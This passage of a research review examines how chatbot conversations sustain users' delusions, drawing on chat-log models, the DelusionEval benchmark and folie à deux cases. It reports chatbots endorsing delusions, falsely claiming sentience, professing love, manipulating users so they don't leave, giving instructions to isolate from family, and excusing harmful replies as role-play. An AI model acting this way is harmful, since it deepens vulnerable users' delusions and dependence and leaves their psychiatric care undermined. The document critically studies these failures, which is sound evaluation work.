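Resetting the totals to zero at the start of each conversation, by contrast, hides influence. A user may return the next morning still believing what the chatbot wrote the night before, and a pasted message or stored memory may also carry the belief over. In the model, an endorsement in the first message of the new conversation counts toward the user's baseline, as if the user had come up with the idea unprompted. Many of the conversations are short, so these resets are frequent.

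The model also doesn't separate corrections from other replies that don't endorse a delusion. A reply that calmly explains why the radiator isn't sending signals counts as 0, and so does a reply about the weather. The eight clean replies in the worked example could be of either kind. An outright correction might clear the effect faster, or it might provoke the user to argue back, but the model doesn't include either possibility. It also gives a mild endorsement the same weight as telling the user that they are God.

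The bias of donated logs toward severe cases also affects these estimates, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. The data therefore probably lack people who dismiss a chatbot's endorsements, and including them would lower the chatbot-to-user estimate. Ten of the 19 users mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the models used by the other eight are unknown, so the estimates may not hold for newer chatbots.

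### Would the delusions have run the same course anyway?

Some psychiatrists and psychologists think that chatbots may be only the latest subject for delusions. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that patients have long believed that radio or television was sending them messages, and that delusions take their material from whatever surrounds a person. On this view, a user who was heading for a psychotic episode would have had one with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot's endorsements only repeat what the user already believes. Arguing with a delusion rarely cures it, which also supports this view, because if contradiction from a chatbot would have changed nothing, its agreement may not have changed much either.

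One patient's history supports both sides. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, while taking a prescribed stimulant, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

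She recovered on antipsychotic medication. Her psychiatrist later stopped it and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this second episode fits the view that the chatbot's role is "more coincidental than causal". Yet after reading the logs from before the first episode, they conclude that the chatbot clearly helped the delusions form.

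The second episode is weaker evidence for the echo view than it looks. Sleep loss and the stimulant were present both times, so they may well have been enough to make her psychotic. But the belief about her brother was no longer new, and the first chatbot had helped her build it. An old belief can return without anyone encouraging it again. Mehta and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of delayed effect because it starts each conversation from zero.

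The model does contribute something, contrary to the simplest form of the echo view. If chatbots merely copied users, their endorsements of a delusion should add nothing to a prediction based on the users' own endorsements. A patient can also read a message into anything a television presenter says, even though the presenter isn't responding to the viewer. If chatbots mattered only in that way, the user's next message should depend little on whether the last reply endorsed the delusion. The comparison of the two models counts against both explanations.

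A more careful version of the argument still holds, because something outside the chat, such as lack of sleep, may be driving the user's conviction. Some of the user's messages only tell the chatbot to go on and don't show that conviction, but the chatbot may still write replies that fit it. Its endorsements would then help to predict the user's next message without having affected the user.

Mistakes in the labels would have the same result. When researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that the labelling model had missed about one in five of the users' endorsements, and that about a third of the messages it marked as endorsements weren't. If the labelling model misses a user's endorsement, the chatbot's reply can still reflect what the user wrote, and the analysis will attribute influence to the chatbot. On their project website, Mehta and colleagues fairly describe their evidence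 as "consistent with feedback loops".

Hospital records have so far done little to show who keeps a harmful turn going. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six others, the delusion was about the chatbot.

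If these judgments are right, chatbots sustain a psychosis much more often than they start one. But the researchers selected the patients because their chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, so the study can't test whether chatbots worsen psychosis. The raters worked from clinicians' notes, not chat logs, which may be why they placed nobody in a fourth category, for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user. The logs of the 19 harmed users are full of such stories.

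Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Chatbots may be especially harmful early in an illness, or people may go to a chatbot to talk when their minds start to change and they don't yet know why. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

Individual cases can at least show that a chatbot may reinforce a psychosis that began for another reason. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with substance-induced mania. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. It may have made him harder to treat even if it did not make him ill.

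### Evidence from experiments

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, but they can randomly assign healthy people to different chatbots and measure changes in milder beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against it. With the standard version of the model, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale after arguments for the theory and fell by 12.9 after arguments against it.

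One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims. On average, the correction also left people slightly less sure than they had been at the start.

Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so hidden conviction can't explain these results. Chatbots can change people's beliefs, at least about conspiracy theories on which they are undecided. But these beliefs were easy to correct, which suggests they were unlike delusions, since delusions by definition resist contrary evidence. GPT-4o was also following instructions to persuade, while the harmed users' chatbots presumably had none.

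*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. Its 557 participants tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot showed them another set.

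One group used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on which sets of numbers to show. Only 5.9% of this group found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. In another group, the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, which often contradicted the user's guess. In that group, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot mainly preserved confidence that contrary examples would have lowered.

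Batista and Griffiths explain this with a short piece of probability theory. A user has seen some data d₀ and settles on a hypothesis h*, with probability p(h|d₀). A neutral source would supply its next example from the world. A sycophantic chatbot supplies one that fits h*, and the user, unaware of this, updates as if it had come from the world. Averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis after the example is exactly what it was before:

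E[p(h|d₀, d₁)] = p(h|d₀)

As a group, the users have learned nothing, but each has become surer of their own guess because the chatbot keeps giving them examples that fit it. This can happen even if the user is rational and the chatbot says nothing false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar result by simulating a chatbot that reports only facts but selects the ones that confirm what the user suspects.

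Mehta and colleagues could miss this kind of influence entirely, because a list of true but carefully chosen facts may not count as an endorsement. So the model could overstate chatbot-to-user influence because of hidden conviction and understate it because of selective facts, and we can't tell from the logs which error is larger.

The experiments make it plausible that chatbots strengthen delusions, but they don't show by how much, because guessing a number rule is very different from believing that one has awakened a machine. A middle position fits the evidence best at present. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, treat the chatbot as a source of stress that acts on people who are already vulnerable. Mehta and colleagues take up this idea and add a 2004 finding that 11% of healthy adults had more delusional ideas than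 the average patient in hospital with psychotic symptoms. The patients were more preoccupied and distressed by their ideas, and believed them more firmly. A chatbot that is always ready to return to the subject could plausibly increase preoccupation and conviction, even in someone who would have had the idea anyway.

Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. To tell whether the chatbot strengthens a belief or only repeats it, these studies would also need a record made outside the chat, such as a daily log of how convinced the person is and how long they slept. Researchers could then check whether conviction rose before or after the chatbot endorsed the belief.

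## Why does the exchange continue once it has turned?

A harmful exchange can continue because of the conversation history or because of what the person wants and believes. The chatbot bases every reply on that history, which by then contains the harm. When researchers lengthen or alter the history, the next reply gets worse in some models and better in others. The person's reasons for staying are harder to test. The evidence about them consists of correlations in chat logs, writing by users who were harmed, and a mathematical model of how true statements could mislead a reasonable person.

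### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues built *DelusionEval* by cutting the logs of harmed users into stretches of up to 20 messages. They kept 589 stretches that each clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, professing love or discouraging self-harm. The model under test replies to each user message, and GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows the behaviour.

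The researchers discard each reply because the user's next message was a response to a different chatbot. Suppose a tested model tells the woman with the noisy neighbour that footsteps carry through old buildings. Her next message in the transcript might still thank the chatbot for confirming that the man is monitoring her, which would make no sense. Discarding the replies also gives every model the same histories and keeps one bad reply from affecting the next nine.

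*DelusionEval* tests only how a model continues a harmful conversation that another chatbot helped to create. A model that would have steered the user away at message 3 still has to answer message 19, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether a model would start a harmful turn itself.

For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers also added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations. Failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. The rise is more informative than the level because the score covers every reply in a stretch where the user has voiced suicidal thoughts. Some of those replies answer messages about something else, so some "failures" may be harmless. The original chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 28.0% of the same replies, although the researchers had picked the stretches because they contained such discouragement.

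Even the rise is less certain than it looks, because the two percentages come from different sets of stretches. The lower one is based on all 40, which came from six users, and the higher one only on those with 350 earlier messages available. Those very long conversations may have been harder cases from the start. The researchers repeated the analysis using the same stretches throughout for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but report no such check for self-harm.

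### Is it length, or imitation?

To separate length from imitation of the chatbot's own earlier replies, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression:

y = α + β(depth) × (N / 100) + β(prior) × (p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier messages that show it. The depth coefficient measures how the likelihood of the behaviour varies with the length of the history when p is held fixed.

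Each additional 100 messages was associated with a rise of 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and about 6 points in relationship behaviour, such as professing love or claiming a special bond with the user. If the increase in delusional behaviour stayed constant over 350 messages, GPT-5.4's rate would rise from 15.6% to nearly 30%.

Imitation of the same behaviour therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. But N also stands for everything else in the added messages, including the user's own delusional statements, which the regression leaves out, and other things the chatbot wrote. For example, when the outcome is endorsing a delusion, p doesn't include earlier declarations of love. Length may matter only because it brings in more of this material. The result also doesn't count against the strong self-influence that Mehta and colleagues estimated from the logs, since p enters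 the regression as a separate cause.

The most likely mechanism is in-context learning, a model's tendency to adapt its output to patterns in the text it is given. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, compare delusional conversations to many-shot jailbreaking, a way of bypassing a model's safety training by filling its context with examples of forbidden replies. The model becomes more likely to produce such a reply as the number of examples grows. A user in a delusional spiral is almost certainly not attempting a jailbreak, but after a few hundred messages the context may contain much the same kind of material.

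### Differences between models

Models vary widely in how readily they continue a harmful exchange. Moore and colleagues replayed conversation excerpts chosen for each behaviour, and the table shows the percentage of replies with that behaviour. The last row gives the percentages for the original chatbots' replies.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
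|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

GPT-5.4 had an overall rate of delusional behaviour of 15.6%, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. It almost never endorsed a delusion, but in 41.1% of the relevant replies it still used themes of awakening and emerging consciousness. In one exchange, the user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, and GPT-5.4 answered, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset." The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

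Bigger models were not reliably safer, and neither were models that reasoned for longer before answering. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour fell by 2.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The written reasoning of another model, Qwen3.5, suggests why extra thought may not help. A user wanted to travel the world telling the story of the chatbot's "inception" and urging people to let their AI choose a name. The model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through her love. It then wrote that this was the mission it was born for. It had treated the conversation as fiction with established rules, while the user was apparently making travel plans. According to Moore and colleagues, Qwen3.5 often justified harmful replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play.

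These figures may not match what users see. Nearly all such tests use a programming interface, which lacks the consumer product's hidden instructions and stored memories. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited 56 conversations of 20 turns each to compare the two. Newer models have also appeared since *DelusionEval*, which covers no models later than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### When more history makes a chatbot safer

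A long harmful history can also act as a warning. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models on one 116-turn conversation. One of the researchers had held it with GPT-5.0 Instant while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man. Lee begins with philosophical speculation and becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation he can edit. By the end, the chatbot has taken the name "Anima", claimed to be conscious and started a shared log of evidence.

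The researchers then sent each model the same test messages with none of this history, with the first 50 turns, or with all of it. In one message, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro also grew riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast had less room to deteriorate because it already scored 1.65 with no history. When a user with no history proposed cutting off his family, Grok gave him step-by-step instructions.

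The risk scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, by contrast, stayed close to zero, and their safety scores rose with more history. They often used the relationship Lee thought he had with the chatbot, and took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of course wouldn't feel like a betrayal to him. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that a model can treat the earlier dialogue either as a worldview to adopt or as evidence about the user.

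This result differs from *DelusionEval*, in which GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.2, got worse with more history, perhaps because the two experiments add different kinds of history. Nicholls and colleagues start with no history, so the first 50 turns give the model its first evidence that the user is unwell. In *DelusionEval*, the model can usually already see some of the harmful stretch, and the extra messages come from before it. They may add little new evidence of danger but a lot of shared vocabulary and affection. More history might therefore improve a careful model's responses until the problem is obvious, and make them worse after that. Nobody has tested this by adding messages to one conversation from the first to the several hundredth.

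The study of Lee is also small. Only twelve test messages went to every model at all three lengths, with one reply collected each time, and the raters could see how much history came before each reply. Two of the replies were repeated five times each, with largely the same results. Lee's story is also more clearly alarming than many real conversations.

GPT-4o's replies are also good evidence that a model can inherit a persona from its context. With no history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. After the full history, it wrote as Anima and called itself "an emergent mind". GPT-5.0 Instant had already become Anima in that transcript, and GPT-4o continued in the same voice, with nothing in the format to show that another model had written those turns. This was not persona drift, a gradual change from a chatbot's usual character to another one. The study's only case of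 drift is the original conversation, in which a researcher was deliberately escalating the story.

### Models that change their answers

Models can also change their stated opinions during a conversation, even when nobody is deluded. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests. Each model then had a ten-round discussion with another model and answered the same questions again.

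After a debate in which each side argued a position, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers. The models also did tasks in which their choice of action implied an opinion. After a debate, GPT-5 changed about 41% of these choices and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40%.

When the researchers varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, stated opinions shifted early and then levelled off, while actions kept shifting. If the same holds in a harmful conversation, a chatbot might agree with a user's suspicion early on but help the user act on it only much later. That would fit the invented conversation, in which the chatbot first agreed that the neighbour was monitoring the woman and ended by wording her accusation.

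It can be reasonable to change one's mind about a moral dilemma after hearing good arguments, and the partner in this experiment was a fluent model, not a distressed person. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to political questions after doing web research, so its answers probably don't change just because someone asks twice, although those questions were different from the ones used here. The experiment makes it plausible that talk alone can greatly change a chatbot's position in ten rounds, but it doesn't show that a user's delusion would change it as much.

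### The paths a conversation can take

Some conversations that turn harmful stop getting worse. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and a model playing vulnerable users. Each simulated user had one of five conditions, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as seeking confirmation of a belief or permission for something risky. A judging model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

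The researchers sorted the conversations by how these ratings changed:

- In low-risk conversations, the ratings hardly rose at all.
- In gradual escalation, they climbed turn by turn.
- In early escalation, they jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- In recovery, they rose and then fell.

On average, risk rose as conversations went on, and fastest for simulated users with mania or psychosis. It also rose earlier and more sharply when the user sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted it to glorify an extreme state of mind.

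The sorting method, k-means clustering, divides data into as many groups as the researchers ask for, so the number four has no special significance. The simulated users were also instructed to provoke unsafe replies, and no conversation lasted longer than ten turns. The rise in risk is therefore partly a result of that pressure, and the study can't show how often real users follow each path. Still, some conversations recovered, so a harmful reply doesn't always lead to more.

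Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested directly how a harmful reply affects later ones. In 482 conversations, they replaced the first reply rated at least 7 with a calmer version, then compared how the conversation continued from the calmer and original replies. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the calmer version, by an estimated 0.41 points on the ten-point scale. This difference showed no clear sign of fading over five turns.

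This comes close to the experiment that the chat logs couldn't provide, in which someone changes a chatbot's earlier replies and observes how its later ones differ. It supports the idea that a chatbot's harmful replies help to produce more of them, though the average effect is modest. Some of the effect may have come from the simulated user, who also read the calmer reply and could respond differently.

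Rewriting the user's message just before the harmful reply improved the chatbot's answer far more than rewriting one of the chatbot's own messages did. The effects were about 1.7 and 0.4 standard deviations, respectively, calculated by dividing each reported test statistic by the square root of 482. They aren't fully comparable, because the first was measured on the next reply and the second on a reply one turn later. Still, they resemble the pattern in the logs, where the user had a strong, brief influence and the chatbot a weaker, longer one.

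### Chatbots that notice and stay

A chatbot may recognise that something is wrong and still do nothing to end the exchange. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 models. At first, the imaginary user is stressed and asks an ordinary question about online privacy. By day 3 he is losing sleep because he thinks someone is watching him through his devices, and by the end he is psychotic. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as possible signs of a mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model advised the user to take a break from chatbots.

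| Pattern | Models | First treated as a clinical problem | Days with advice to step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Late, unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Building the delusion together | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |

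Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 don't fit neatly into any row. They recognised the problem on days 5 and 6 respectively, and advised the user to step away on 23 and 24 days. Together with Haiku 4.5, they account for 75 of the 93 days on which any model gave this advice.

The two GPT-5.1 models came to describe the user's state in clinical terms and offered warmth and reassurance, but they never suggested that he talk to them less. By then he had made the chatbot part of his delusion, so continuing to talk with him may have undercut what the models told him. The four models in the last row also responded to his decline, with more emotional support and more psychological interpretation, but they never treated it as a clinical problem. One model, Claude Opus 4.1, used its ability to close a conversation and ended the exchange instead of answering the final message.

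Sending people away has its own risks. Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's response premature, because on day 3 the user's experiences were still ambiguous and he might have benefited from explanation and reassurance first. Their study can't show whether leaving early or staying was better for him, because the script ran to day 30 whatever the model wrote, so the user could neither take the advice nor recover. Each model also went through the script only once.

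### Why the person stays

Real users can leave, and many of those in the chat logs did not. Moore and colleagues looked for messages that went with longer conversations, using a separate regression for each of their codes:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + ε

The remaining conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative point. It was over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These figures come from raising e to the power β₁, which gives a ratio because the outcome is a logarithm.

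The regression can't show that romance keeps people talking, although Moore and colleagues write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". If a conversation has T messages in total and a fraction f is complete, the number remaining is T × (1 − f), and its logarithm is log T + log(1 − f). The regression holds f fixed, so only T can vary. In effect, it compares the total lengths of the conversations in which the two kinds of message occur, and what happened after the romantic message hardly affects the result.

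For example, one conversation has 100 messages and turns romantic only in the last 20. Another has 50 messages and no romance. Message 90 of the first is romantic and has 10 messages after it, while message 45 of the second, at the same relative point, has 5. The romantic message appears to double the remaining length, even though the first conversation had outlasted the second by 30 messages before anyone wrote anything romantic.

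Long conversations may therefore turn romantic because they have more time to do so. Lonelier users may also both write more and fall in love more easily. The regression does not adjust for such differences between users. Moore and colleagues do account for the similarity between messages from the same user, but this affects only the margin of error. A fairer comparison would take conversations that had all reached, say, message 50, and check whether those that turned romantic at that message went on for longer. Even then, a user who was going to keep talking anyway might be more likely to write "I love you" at that point.

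Users' messages suggest some of their reasons for continuing. Many users in the logs believed their chatbot was unique and conscious, and feared it would be erased. They devised rituals and coded messages to preserve its memory and to check that it was still the same chatbot in each new session. For someone who believes this, closing the conversation means abandoning a friend. One user, after concluding that the chatbot might have lied, wrote that a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight. So I won't either."

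A user may also continue because other sources of advice come to look worse. Nicholls and colleagues describe how family, friends and clinicians can begin to seem less credible than the chatbot as the user invests more in the shared story. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests models on scripted conversations, includes this shift in its third phase, when the user's beliefs become fixed and the user withdraws from other points of view and makes the chatbot a sole confidant. The phases are a proposal about how such cases develop, not a measurement, but they would explain why a user could continue for weeks without hearing a contrary opinion.

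Some apps also make it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025), cited by Moore and colleagues, found that companion apps use emotional manipulation when users try to end a conversation. An app might answer a goodbye by making the user feel guilty for leaving. Such pressure could matter more at this point than earlier, because the conversation would otherwise end. It could also prolong a delusional conversation without mentioning the delusion, so a filter for delusional content would miss it. How much this contributed to the spirals in the logs is unknown. At least 11 of the 19 users were talking to ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app, and none of the 28 codes covers farewells.

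### How true statements can mislead a rational person

A person might also keep a false belief because the evidence seems to favour it. Kartik Chandra and colleagues model this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In the model, the chatbot presents selected true facts, and the user updates the belief after each one using Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the new fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

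A simplified example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. The woman with the upstairs neighbour starts 10% sure that he is following her movements. Each evening she voices her suspicion, and the chatbot tells her about one of the three noises a device has recorded that day. A noise is odd if it coincides with her own steps and ordinary if it doesn't. If the man were following her, 60% of noises would be odd, compared with 40% by coincidence if he weren't. An odd noise therefore multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and an ordinary one divides them by 1.5.

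In fact he isn't following her. A neutral chatbot picks one of the three noises at random, so after 20 days she will typically have heard about 8 odd noises and 12 ordinary ones. Her odds fall from 1/9 to 1/9 × 1.5⁻⁴, a probability of about 2%. A sycophantic chatbot's reports are also true, but it picks an odd noise whenever there is at least one, which happens on 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of days. She will typically hear about 16 odd noises and 4 ordinary ones. Her odds rise to 1/9 × 1.5¹², or about 14 to 1, so she is 94% sure that he is following her.

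Her only mistake was to treat the reports as a fair sample. If she had known how the chatbot chose them, she would have reasoned that it could find an odd noise on 94% of days if the man were following her and on 78% if he weren't. An odd report would then multiply her odds by only 1.2. An ordinary report would mean that all three noises were ordinary, and would divide her odds by 3.4. The same 20 reports would have lowered her estimate of the probability that he was following her from 10% to 1.4%. But to reason this way, she would have needed to know how many noises the chatbot had passed over, and she couldn't work that number out just from knowing that chatbots tend to flatter people.

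The direction of the spiral depends on what she says. If she had said the noises meant nothing, which she thought more likely, the same chatbot would have picked out ordinary noises and reassured her. This also explains why the average belief stays constant in Batista and Griffiths's result. Their users voice each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, so the pushes in different directions cancel out. Worried people, however, probably bring up what they fear even when they think it unlikely, and a chatbot that supports whatever they bring up will then make the fear grow.

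Her continued asking is an assumption of the model, so the model can't explain why she comes back every evening. In the model, a few weeks of fair reports would also change her mind again. People with established delusions generally don't change their minds this way, so the model better explains how a suspicion hardens than why a delusion persists.

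## What does folie à deux teach about the two roles?

Psychiatrists have long studied pairs of people who share a delusion and asked which person started it. Their cases show that someone who adopts a delusion can help to sustain it, even in the person it came from. The cases are less helpful for deciding whether a chatbot's user resembles the person who started the delusion or the one who adopted it. Psychiatrists traditionally find out who started a delusion by separating the pair, but in the clinical reports discussed here, patients who lost access to a chatbot also received other treatment, so the effect of separation is hard to isolate.

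### An inducer and an induced partner

The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret named the condition *folie à deux*, "madness of two", in 1877. In the classic case, a mentally ill person (the inducer) passes a delusion to someone who was previously well (the induced partner). *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) lists the original conditions: the inducer is the more intelligent and dominant of the two, the two live closely together with little outside contact, and the delusion is about something that could happen in real life. The induced partner is expected to recover soon after the two separate.

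Living with a deluded person is rarely enough to cause a shared delusion. Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, point out that many people with schizophrenia live with relatives who never share their delusions. One explanation they discuss is that a dependent partner accepts the delusion because rejecting it might damage the relationship. Isolation then removes anyone who might contradict it. One of their patients, a mother in Kerala, India, believed that her neighbours were plotting to poison her and her son. She made him stay indoors and cut off contact with them.

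Folie à deux no longer has its own diagnosis in the main psychiatric manuals. The American manual's fourth edition, DSM-IV, called it shared psychotic disorder. DSM-5 lists it under "other specified" psychotic disorders, as delusional symptoms in the partner of someone with delusional disorder (Shaikh and Lai, 2022, *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*). The World Health Organization's ICD-10 called it induced delusional disorder, and ICD-11 classifies such cases as delusional disorder.

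### Four types

In 1942 the psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and described four types. The table follows the definitions that Shaikh and Lai give.

| Type | How the delusion starts | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed (*imposée*) | A psychotic person passes it to a mentally sound partner. | The partner's delusion disappears. |
| Communicated (*communiquée*) | The partner resists for a long time, then becomes psychotic too. | The partner keeps the delusion. |
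| Simultaneous (*simultanée*) | Two predisposed people develop the same psychosis at the same time. | Not part of the definition |
| Induced (*induite*) | A person who is already psychotic adopts new delusions from another psychotic person. | Not part of the definition |

In the imposed type, the inducer both starts and sustains the partner's delusion. In the communicated type, the inducer starts it, but the partner then sustains it alone. A simultaneous psychosis has no inducer, so both people would probably stay ill when apart. In the induced type, separation might remove the ideas the partner took from the inducer, but it would presumably leave the psychosis the partner already had.

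Recovery after separation is part of the definition of the imposed type, so finding that separation cures imposed delusions isn't a discovery. A doctor also can't tell whether a new pair's delusion is imposed or communicated until the two people have spent time apart.

### How alike the partners are

The idea of a sick inducer and a healthy partner is partly wrong. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, searched for cases published between the end of 1993 and 2005. They found 64 and included the 42 that met their criteria, each with one inducer and one induced partner.

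The inducers' most common diagnoses were delusional disorder (15) and schizophrenia (13), but some had depression or bipolar disorder, and one had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Of the induced partners, 30 had only the induced delusion. The other 12 had a further diagnosis, which was schizophrenia in six cases. In an earlier review of cases from 1942 to 1993, 48 of 54 induced partners had further conditions, such as depression or dementia.

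Arnone and colleagues conclude that inducers and induced partners are about equally susceptible to mental illness, but their figures support this only weakly. Ten inducers and five induced partners had a recorded psychiatric history. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 42 pairs, a twofold difference can easily fail to reach significance. Ten inducers and twelve induced partners had a recorded family history of mental illness, though many case reports probably left this out.

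The 12 further diagnoses are better evidence that many induced partners were vulnerable. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the inducer may only trigger an illness that a susceptible person would have developed anyway. Some psychiatrists argue something similar about chatbots. Shared genes can't be the whole explanation, because 22 of the 42 pairs were married or common-law couples.

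The partners' delusions were of the same type, and in 98% of cases equally intense, so symptoms don't reveal who the inducer was. Doctors have to rely on who fell ill first or who dominates. Schopfer and Eshmawey judged a mother to be the inducer partly because she directed her daughter's answers during interviews. A chat log is a better record of the order of events than most families can give, though the more dominant party isn't necessarily the one who wrote first.

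### How often separation is enough

Readers can't calculate a success rate for separation from the review by Arnone and colleagues. Doctors used separation alone for eight of the 42 induced partners, but the review doesn't report how many of those eight recovered. Its treatment categories also overlap, because it lists 13 partners under separation with medication and 26 under "medication alone", which makes 47 treatments for 42 people.

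Arnone and colleagues infer that separation is often insufficient, largely because so many induced partners also received medication. The high rate of prescribing shows that doctors seldom relied on separation alone. It doesn't show that separation failed, because a doctor with a severely disturbed patient may prescribe a drug before seeing whether separation works.

Cases differ in whether the second person improves after separation. eMedicine's *Shared Psychotic Disorder* cites a woman who adopted the delusions of her husband, who had Huntington's disease, a brain disorder. She improved quickly once she was away from him. The Kerala mother's son was 20 and had shared her fears for four years when doctors placed the two in separate wards. They gave him no drugs for nearly a week to find out whether his psychosis was imposed or simultaneous. He got worse, so they started antipsychotics, and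 he recovered fully within a month. A week may have been too short a trial after four years. Kumar and colleagues classify the case as imposed even though separation alone had not helped.

Shaikh and Lai describe 62-year-old twin sisters who both believed that a "magic man" lived in their bodies. The hospital put them in different units, and the induced sister improved markedly by the second day. She had just started an antipsychotic, but such drugs usually take longer to relieve a delusion. Relatives had also noticed that she denied having delusions whenever she was away from her sister. However, doctors had diagnosed her with a psychosis of her own ten years earlier, so she doesn't fit the definition of a mentally sound partner.

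A mother and daughter in Geneva, described by Schopfer and Eshmawey, are perhaps the most useful comparison for chatbots. They spent ten years in near-total isolation, convinced that people around them meant them harm. The mother was the inducer. After the hospital put them on separate wards, the daughter's visits reinforced her mother's delusions, so staff had to strictly limit the visits. Both took antipsychotics. The mother lost her delusions within a few weeks, but the daughter recovered only partly.

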